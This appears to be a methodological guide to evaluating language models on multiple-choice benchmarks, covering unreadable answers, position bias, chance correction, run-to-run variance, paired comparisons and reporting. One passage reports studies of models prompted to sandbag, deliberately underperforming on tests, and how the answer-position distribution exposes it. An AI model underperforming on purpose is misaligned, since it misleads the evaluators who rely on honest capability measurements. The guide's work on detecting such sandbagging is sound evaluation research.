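All four models did better than guessing on the responses the scorer could read. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 have almost the same overall accuracy, but only about a third of R1's responses were readable, and 44% of those were correct. GPT-4o gave many more readable responses, but only 31% of them were correct. GPT-4o evidently did very poorly on the Tibetan questions, but the figures don't support the claim that it did worse than guessing.

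The second scoring rule deletes any complete run of the four letters, such as a repeated list of options, then accepts the response if only one letter remains. R1 scored 27.5% under this rule, so whether it was above or below chance depended on the scoring rule.

Five worked examples raised the scores of most of the weaker models under this second rule. GPT-3.5 went from 3.4% to 18.5% and Qwen2.5-72B from 16.5% to 28.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without examples, fell from 35.6% to 13.6%. Gao and colleagues found that it had answered the five examples again along with the test question, so its responses contained several answer letters. Its fall below chance is therefore not evidence about its ability in Tibetan. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

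### Which checks to run, and in what order

The first two checks use saved responses and cost almost nothing. The other three require new runs.

| Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| 1. Valid-answer rate | the rate drops when the prompt changes |
| 2. Distribution of chosen labels | the model chooses one label much more often than it is the key |
| 3. Shuffled options | the choice stays with the letter when the text moves |
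| 4. Constrained answers | the score recovers when the model can give only a valid label |
| 5. Understanding of the question | the model fails very easy items, or scores as well with the wrong question |

When the valid-answer rate is low, the next step is to read some of the rejected responses and fix the scorer or the answer instruction. The later checks are hard to interpret while many answers are missing.

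For the second check, the evaluator counts how often the model chose each label and how often each label was the key. *PageRecall* (2026) gives an example from a system that answers questions about research papers, which had an ordinary-looking accuracy of 84% on 50 questions. The system chose A 8 times, B 8, C 12 and D 22. *PageRecall* assumes that the keys were spread nearly evenly and concludes that the system chose D about twice as often as it should have. But only eight answers were wrong, so at least 14 of the 22 D answers were correct. D was therefore the key more often than the 12 or 13 times expected from an even split, and the bias was somewhat smaller than it looked.

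Label counts can also reveal a model that is underperforming on purpose. On a test where every response is a valid choice, a model that doesn't know the answers should score near chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a principle from clinical psychology: someone who scores significantly below chance must know the right answers and be avoiding them. But in its experiment, small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), reports no score significantly below chance in any of 12 test conditions. The distribution of chosen positions did change, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

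If all the answers are readable but the score is still far below chance, it is worth checking for simpler faults before suspecting the model. The answer key may be shifted by one position, or the translated instruction may be to choose the incorrect option.

### Moving the correct answer

Shuffling the options distinguishes a preference for a letter from a preference for an answer. The most informative way to do this is to present each item four times, with the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with MMLU and translations of it. The table shows the difference in points between each model's scores at its best and worst positions.

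| Model | English, direct answer | English, direct answer after five examples | English, step by step | Arabic, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 12.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 29.5 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 20.8 |

Reasoning step by step greatly reduced the smallest model's bias in English. The five worked examples made its bias much worse, possibly because their answers were unevenly spread over the letters. Qwen3-32B had a gap of only 2.9 points in English but 29.5 in Arabic, so a small gap in English did not guarantee a small one in other languages. The tests in other languages used 1,425 questions per position, so gaps of two or three points could be due to chance.

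When correct answers are spread evenly across four letters, a bias toward one letter need not lower the average score. A model that can answer 40% of the questions and chooses D for the rest scores 55%, the same as if it guessed at random. When correct answers are spread unevenly, the bias can raise or lower the score, so a prompt that changes the favored letter can change the score without changing which questions the model can answer.

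Repeating items with shuffled options also helps detect a small remaining ability. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that, with five options, the chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is about one in ten million. For a four-option item shown in four orders, the chance of guessing correctly every time is one in 256. On 500 such items, a guesser would get about two right in all four orders, a model that always answers "A" would get none, and a model that knows 5% of the answers would get about 27. The test easily separates this last model from a guesser, although its ordinary score falls within the range expected from guessing.

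### Restricting the answer and testing the question

The fourth check restricts the model's output to valid labels. Kung and Peng (2023) used this method in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* to compare two early instruction-tuned models on classification tasks, where guessing among the allowed answers would score 42.7%.

| Model | Valid answers | Free answer | Restricted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
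| T0 | 64.6% | 34.0% | 51.3% |
| TK-Instruct | 96.2% | 44.3% | 47.1% |

The restriction moved T0 from below both chance and TK-Instruct to above both. Kung and Peng also found that training with one example per task raised a model's share of valid answers from 27% to 97% and its accuracy from 12.8% to 43%. The final accuracy is about what guessing would achieve, so the increase doesn't show a large gain in ability.

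Forcing a chat model to begin its response with an answer letter may produce a different answer from the one it would have written otherwise, and label probabilities have the same problem. It is safer to let the model write its reasoning freely and restrict only the final label.

The last check is whether the model uses the question at all. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) pairs each question with the options of a different question, which should reduce accuracy to chance. If a model scores 33% on a Yoruba test and still scores 33% with mismatched questions, its points above chance come from clues in the options, such as a correct answer that is longer than the others. The same experiment compares the paper's model with a baseline that does not use the question and always picks the option that was most often correct in training.

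A few very easy items in the same language and format can help show why a model scored near or below chance, which the benchmark score alone cannot. If the model gets them right, it can read the language and report a choice, so its low score probably comes from the harder content. If it fails them after passing the other checks, it probably can't understand the questions.

### Correcting for guessing

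Once the answers are readable, a standard correction puts scores with different chance levels on the same scale:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

A chance-corrected score is 1 for a perfect model, 0 on average for a guesser and negative for a model that does worse than guessing (*MuseBench*, 2026). The correction matters because a score of 50% is no better than guessing when the chance level is 50%, but well above it when the chance level is 25% (*FactoryBench*, 2026). An accuracy of 40% becomes 20% after correction if questions have four options and 33% if they have ten.

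*STEER-ME* (2025) uses an older form of the correction, which gives one point for each right answer and subtracts 1/(*m* − 1) for each wrong one, where *m* is the number of options. With four options, 300 right and 200 wrong answers score 300 − 200/3 ≈ 233 points out of 500, or 46.7%, the same result as the first formula.

Neither form of the correction solves the problem of missing answers. GPT-4o's corrected score is −12% if its unreadable Tibetan responses count as wrong, but about +4% if they count as blanks, which carry no penalty. The correction also assumes that the model's guesses are spread evenly across the options.

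The correction is most useful when models start from different scores. For example, an elaborate paraphrase might lower one model's accuracy on four-option items from 45% to 30% and another's from 80% to 55%.

| Change in accuracy | Points lost | Points above chance before | Points above chance after | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% to 30% | 15 | 20 | 5 | 75% |
| 80% to 55% | 25 | 55 | 30 | 45% |

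The weaker model has lost three-quarters of its accuracy above chance, even though it looks more robust in raw points. This is a floor effect, because a model that starts at 45% can lose only about 20 points before it is guessing. The same effect can make a base model look less sensitive to wording than its instruction-tuned version, or a low-resource language look less sensitive than English, because its starting score was already low.

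Reporting both the points lost and the share of above-chance accuracy lost makes sense because the share becomes very uncertain near chance. With 500 items, the score of 30% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the weaker model could be 1 to 9 points above chance after the change. Even if its starting score of 45% is exact, it could have lost between 55% and 95% of its above-chance accuracy.

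## How many runs, rewordings and questions a comparison needs

If a new prompt lowers a model's score by 3 points, the drop may depend on the run, the questions in the test or the exact wording of the new prompt. To find out, an evaluator has to repeat the comparison with more runs, different questions and different wordings of the prompt. Rerunning the same test is easiest, but it can't show whether the drop depends on the questions or the wording.

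### What a seed can fix

Many results come with a phrase such as "averaged over three seeds". A multiple-choice experiment involves at least five random choices, so the phrase means little unless the report says which one the seeds controlled.

| What the seed fixes | What new seeds test |
|---|---|
| The sampled words | whether the model gives the same answer to the same prompt twice |
| The worked examples | whether the score depends on which solved questions come first |
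| The order of the options | whether it depends on the position of the correct answer |
| The choice of items | whether other questions from the benchmark give the same result |
| The paraphrase | whether it depends on one particular rewording |

Varying the runs, the rewordings or the questions doesn't test the effect of the other two. An evaluator who rewords the instruction once and runs 1,000 items ten times has 10,000 responses but has tested only one rewording. Paraphrasing each item is a little better, because the quirks of individual paraphrases average out, but if one model wrote all 1,000 paraphrases, they still share its style.

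*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports two evaluations on GPQA Diamond. The main one averaged over five training runs with a single option order, while the second used one trained copy of each model and ten option orders. In the second, the tuned version of Qwen3-4B led its base version by 2.9 points (39.9% to 37.0%), a smaller lead than with the single order. The reported margins of error are only about 1 point for the base model and 1.4 for the tuned one because they cover only variation from option order. With 198 questions, the choice of questions gives each score a standard error of about 3.4 points.

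Researchers who train their own models can also vary the training seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained their Greek models with new seeds, which changed the starting values and the order of the training data. With a fixed benchmark and greedy decoding, the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling variation that error bars usually cover. They concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their method to measure.

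At temperature 0, new sampling seeds change scores very little. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process images and video, ran one model three times at temperature 0 and found a standard deviation below 0.5 points on every task it checked. The paper warns against using that figure to compare models because it leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of items.

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical runs, because servers process requests in varying batches, which slightly changes how the probabilities are rounded. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, explains that the remaining variation affects items on which the model gives two options almost equal probability. Long reasoning increases the variation, because one early difference can change all the text after it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*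 (Messing, 2026) cites an experiment in which computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations of up to nine points at temperature 0.

### How much scores vary from run to run

Accuracy on a large multiple-choice benchmark usually varies by well under a percentage point between runs, even when many individual answers change. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) ran MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU questions, ten times at each of three temperatures. The table shows results for three of their models at the lowest and highest temperatures. The last column gives the share of questions on which the model chose the same option in at least nine of the ten runs.

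| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Same answer nine times or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.3 | 59.0% | 0.4 | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 1.0 | 42.8% | 0.6 | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.3 | 64.5% | 0.2 | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 1.0 | 61.6% | 0.3 | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 0.1 | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 0.1 | 94% |

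At temperature 1, the base model answered only 11% of the questions consistently, yet its score hardly changed between runs. Temperature also changed the gap between the two 8-billion-parameter models. The instruction-tuned version led by 5.5 points at the lower temperature and by 18.8 at the higher one. Repeating the test ten times at just one of these temperatures would not have revealed that the gap depends on temperature.

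In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) ran each of four instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Pro 50 times at temperature 0.7. The gap between the best and worst run reached 10 points for one model. If every answer varied independently, their standard errors imply that a single run would have a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points. The best and worst of 50 runs would then typically be about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 points.

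| Model | Gap between best and worst run | Gap expected from independent sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | about 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.9 | about 0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.3 | about 1.2 |
| Ministral 8B | 1.5 | about 1.5 |

The last two models' scores varied about as much as expected from sampling, but the two Llama models' scores varied far more. Something probably affected whole runs, such as a server fault or a batch of answers that the scorer couldn't read. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this. An evaluator who finds such a gap should read the responses from the worst run before attributing it to seed variance.

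Their results also show that greedy decoding can shift a model's score as well as remove noise. Ministral scored 39.7% with greedy decoding but averaged 36.3% over the 50 sampled runs. The two settings measure different things, so it is misleading to compare a base model at one setting with a tuned model at the other.

Scores vary more between runs on smaller benchmarks. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports standard deviations across eight runs of under 2 points on GPQA and under 0.5 on larger benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which used mathematics problems with written answers, the standard deviation across 20 seeds ranged from 5 to 15 points. One of those test sets has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by more than 3 points.

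### Adding up the sources of error

The variance of a score is the sum of contributions from its different sources, and each contribution shrinks only when the evaluator adds more of the thing that causes it. A shortened version of Messing's formula, for *n* items, *w* rewordings and *r* runs of each, is

variance = σ²(items)/*n* + σ²(rewordings)/*w* + σ²(items × rewordings)/(*nw*) + σ²(runs)/(*nwr*)

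The first term covers differences in difficulty between items, and the second covers rewordings that raise or lower scores overall. The third covers rewordings that help on some items and hurt on others. The fourth covers answers that change between runs of the same prompt.

Suppose a model scores 70% on 500 items, and the scores from different templates have a standard deviation of 3 points. At 70% accuracy, the variance of a single right-or-wrong mark is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Say that 0.14 of this comes from the items, 0.03 from items that suit particular templates and 0.04 from changes between runs. With one template and one run, the standard error is

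√(0.14/500 + 0.03² + 0.03/500 + 0.04/500) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 points

The ordinary formula, √(0.21/500), gives 2.0 points because it leaves out the template. If the evaluator can afford 2,500 responses instead of 500, there are several ways to spend them:

| Design | Responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one template, one run | 500 | 3.6 |
| 500 items, one template, five runs | 2,500 | 3.5 |
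| 2,500 items, one template, one run | 2,500 | 3.1 |
| 500 items, five templates, one run each | 2,500 | 2.2 |

No number of items or runs can bring the error below 3 points with a single template.

The best design is different when templates matter less. On MMLU with three models, Messing found that items contributed about 80% of the variance and prompt terms only 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four templates. Extra responses were best used on more items, then on more templates once the items ran out. Using those responses to run everything three times instead gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large.

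Messing also wrote a fifth template without the instruction to answer with a letter, but the length limit cut off many of the responses to it. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

A small pilot can provide the estimates. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes running 100 random items ten times each, then choosing enough runs that the average variance within items, divided by the number of runs, is much smaller than the variance between items. With the invented figures above, those variances are 0.04 and 0.17, so two or three runs would be enough. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the limit on what more runs can achieve on a programming benchmark, where items accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance, depending on the model. Even unlimited runs would therefore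 reduce the standard error by only 3% to 23%.

The pilot needs to repeat at least some prompts exactly, because one run of each item under each rewording isn't enough to separate the last two terms of the formula. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for Brittlebench. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about tests that use language models as judges, and adds that more items don't reduce the error from using only one judge.

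### Comparing two prompts on the same items

A comparison of two prompts needs fewer items than the last section suggests, because both prompts can use the same ones. A hard item is hard under both, so its difficulty cancels out. Suppose a plain and an elaborate prompt give these results on 500 items:

| | Right with elaborate prompt | Wrong with elaborate prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right with plain prompt | 310 | 40 |
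| Wrong with plain prompt | 25 | 125 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 67%. Only the 40 lost answers and the 25 gained ones carry information about the difference. If *b* is the number lost and *c* the number gained, the standard error of the change is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(65 − 225/500) / 500 ≈ 1.6 points

If the evaluator ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error would be 2.9 points.

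Even with pairing, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 0.1. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 8%, which is how often 65 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 25. This is some evidence of a real loss, but one run is not enough to establish it. If the true rates matched those in the table, the evaluator would need about 1,100 items for an 80% chance of a significant result.

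Some of the 65 changes would have happened even with the same prompt. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a language model judged the same responses twice with the same settings. The total score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. The paper recommends comparing every change of setup with an unchanged repeat. In the example above, if a second run of the plain prompt also lost about 30 answers and gained about 30, almost all of the changes could be noise.

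When an evaluator runs each prompt several times, they first average each item's marks for each prompt and then take the difference between the two averages. If the model got an item right in eight of ten runs with the plain prompt and five of ten with the elaborate one, the difference for that item is −0.3. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of items. Treating ten runs of 500 items as 5,000 separate questions would make the standard error much too small.

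Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separately measured the noise from the choice of questions and the noise from sampling answers for over 100,000 pairs of models. At the usual temperatures of 0.7 to 1, the noise from sampling answers typically added more error to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant, or by 8 points with pairing. Pairing and averaging over many runs lowered this to between 2 and 4 points.

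Repeated runs are useful in a paired comparison, although Messing found them a waste when estimating a single score. In a single score, differences in question difficulty add much more error than run-to-run noise does. Pairing removes most of those differences and leaves the run-to-run noise, which averaging reduces. With the invented variances from the previous section, ten runs of each prompt would lower the standard error of the difference between two templates from 1.7 to 1.2 points.

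### GSM-Symbolic

A re-analysis of a well-known arithmetic experiment shows how much the number of original questions matters. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2025), Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 new versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems by changing names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions, and the researchers suggested that the models were not really reasoning.

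The 5,000 new problems still come from only 100 originals. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test with 20 open-weight models and used a statistical model that takes this into account:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + effect of a new version + difficulty of the original question

The last term has a separate value for each of the 100 questions. The estimate of the effect's uncertainty comes from refitting the model 2,000 times, each time to 100 questions redrawn at random, with all versions of a question kept together.

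The change was statistically significant for eight of the 20 models. An earlier, simpler calculation had given ten. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 7.1-point drop was not significant, because its 77% score on the original problems comes from just 100 answers.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in range. When Długosz and colleagues controlled for the sum of the logarithms of the numbers in each problem, the drop remained significant for four of the eight models. Harder arithmetic therefore probably caused part of the original drop, so a lower score on the new problems doesn't necessarily mean that a model memorised the old ones.

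The new versions may still have had an effect. In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on them than on the originals, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. These drops are not independent evidence, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have unusually easy numbers, all the models would do better on them. The re-analysis weakens the claim that each model has a reasoning problem, but it does not explain the fairly consistent drop in scores.

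### A full experiment with invented numbers

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether elaborate wording lowers a base model's scores more than those of its instruction-tuned version, in English and in Swahili. All figures in this example are invented.

The test has 500 four-option items. In each language, five writers each produce a plain and an elaborate version of every item, which makes five paraphrase sets. Swahili speakers check the translations. Each set has three seeds of its own, which fix the worked examples and the option order. For a given seed, both models get the same examples and the same order at both levels of wording. The examples are always in plain language. The evaluator uses a plain five-shot prompt and label probabilities for both models, so every answer is valid and there are no sampled words to vary. The whole design needs 60,000 answers:

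2 models × 2 levels × 2 languages × 5 sets × 3 seeds × 500 items

These are the average accuracies:

| Model | English, plain | English, elaborate | Swahili, plain | Swahili, elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 66.0% | 60.5% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Instruction-tuned | 74.0% | 71.5% | 55.0% | 51.0% |

In English, elaborate wording costs the base model 5.5 points and the instruction-tuned model 2.5. It is not enough to test each loss separately, because one can be significant and the other not even when they are almost the same size. The evaluator has to test the difference between them:

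extra loss = (base plain − base elaborate) − (tuned plain − tuned elaborate) = 5.5 − 2.5 = 3.0

Here is the extra loss in English for each set and seed:

| Paraphrase set | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 2.4 | −1.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

An evaluator who had run only the second seed of set 2 would have reached the opposite conclusion. In that run the base model fell from 65.0% to 61.2% and the instruction-tuned model from 74.6% to 69.0%, so the instruction-tuned model appeared to lose more. All four scores are within 2.5 points of their averages, and the run would not look suspicious. With only the second seed of set 3, the evaluator would have reported an extra loss of 7 points.

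Single runs are this unreliable because the extra loss is the difference between two paired comparisons and combines the errors of both. If each comparison has a standard error of 1.6 points, as in the earlier example, the extra loss has a standard error of 1.6 × √2, or about 2.3 points, not counting any uncertainty about the paraphrases.

Averaging over all 15 seeds helps, but the result still depends on the choice of paraphrases and items. The five set averages have a standard deviation of 1.65, which gives a standard error of 1.65/√5 = 0.74. This includes the variation between seeds, because no two sets share a seed. For the items, the evaluator calculates each item's extra loss, averaged over the 15 seeds. If these 500 values have a standard deviation of 22 points, the standard error is 22/√500, or about 1.0. Together they give

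√(0.74² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.24 points

This is slightly too large, because the two parts share some random variation. The extra loss of 3.0 points therefore has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 5.5, and a *p*-value of about 0.02. The statistical model that Długosz and colleagues used could also estimate the extra loss and its uncertainty if it included terms for the paraphrase set and for the combination of model and wording.

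In Swahili the extra loss is only 1.0 point, with a standard error of, say, 1.5. The difference between the two languages is 2.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, which is too uncertain to conclude that the base model's weakness is specific to English. The floor effect may also hide part of the Swahili loss, because the base model starts just 16 points above chance.

The experiment also includes only one base model and its instruction-tuned version, so the conclusion applies only to that pair, however many seeds the evaluator adds. To make a claim about base models in general, the evaluator would need several pairs from different developers and would count each pair's average extra loss as one observation.

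### When there are many comparisons

A 5% significance threshold means that a test will find an effect 5% of the time when there isn't one. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Experiments on wording quickly exceed 20 tests, since five phrases, four models and three benchmarks make 60 comparisons. In the Wharton researchers' 40 comparisons of threats and tips with a baseline, about two would have been significant by chance, and they found five.

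The Holm–Bonferroni method limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The evaluator sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest. With 20 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. In the GSM-Symbolic re-analysis, phi-2 had a *p*-value below 0.001 and passed. The next smallest was 0.013 for Phi-3.5-mini, above the 0.0026 required. So only one of the eight significant changes, phi-2's fall of 20 points, remains significant after the correction.

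Długosz and colleagues report both versions because they were mainly interested in how individual models fail. Reporting both is reasonable, as long as readers know that the other seven results are worth following up but are not established effects.

The invented experiment tested English, Swahili and the difference between them. With three tests, the smallest *p*-value would have to be below 0.05/3 = 0.017, so the English result, at 0.02, is narrowly not significant. It would have been significant if the evaluator had named English as the one main test before collecting any data, but not if they chose it after seeing the results.

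Picking the best or worst prompt after seeing the scores causes a similar problem. Messing calculates the expected gain from reporting the best of several versions by multiplying the standard deviation of their scores by the average maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. If five equally good templates differ only through random variation with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best will on average score about 3.5 points above the mean and the worst about 3.5 below.

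Evaluators should also decide in advance when to stop adding runs. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a set of guidelines for testing software tools built on language models, recommends adding runs until the estimate reaches a chosen precision or the budget runs out. This is safer than adding runs until the result becomes significant, which will eventually happen even if there is no real difference.

### What to report

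A reader should be able to repeat the comparison and to see which kinds of variation it covered. The report should state:

- the exact version of each model, whether it is a base or instruction-tuned model, and whether the prompt used a chat template;
- the full text of every template, framing phrase and worked example, and the language of each part;
- how many items the test used and how the evaluator chose them;
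- who or what wrote the paraphrases and translations, how people checked them, and how many items the checks removed;
- the scoring rule, the temperature, the limit on response length, and the valid-answer rate in every condition;
- which random choices the seeds controlled, and how many seeds there were of each kind;
- the average score and the score for every rewording, along with the chance level;
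- the number of answers lost and gained in each paired comparison, and how many changed when nothing in the prompt did;
- the size of each difference, its standard error, and the sources of variation that the error covers;
- how many comparisons the evaluator made, including the ones that showed nothing, and any correction for them.

Evaluators often do not say which sources of variation their error bars cover. On the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents on 89 computer tasks, the error bars reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks. These error bars did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also included the variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the error bars overlapped for all 16 pairs.

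For experiments with several paraphrases, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) suggests reporting the average accuracy over all wordings, along with the worst case (the share of questions answered correctly under every wording) and the best case (the share answered correctly under at least one). The worst and best cases depend on the number of wordings, so that number should be reported too. Publishing the score for every item, wording and seed lets other researchers calculate these figures themselves.

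For the invented experiment, the English result could read: "Elaborate wording lowered accuracy by 5.5 points for the base model and 2.5 points for the instruction-tuned model. The base model's drop was 3.0 points larger, with a standard error of 1.2 that covers 500 items and five paraphrase sets with three seeds each. This difference was not significant after correction for three tests (uncorrected *p* = 0.02), and it had the opposite sign for one of the 15 seeds."
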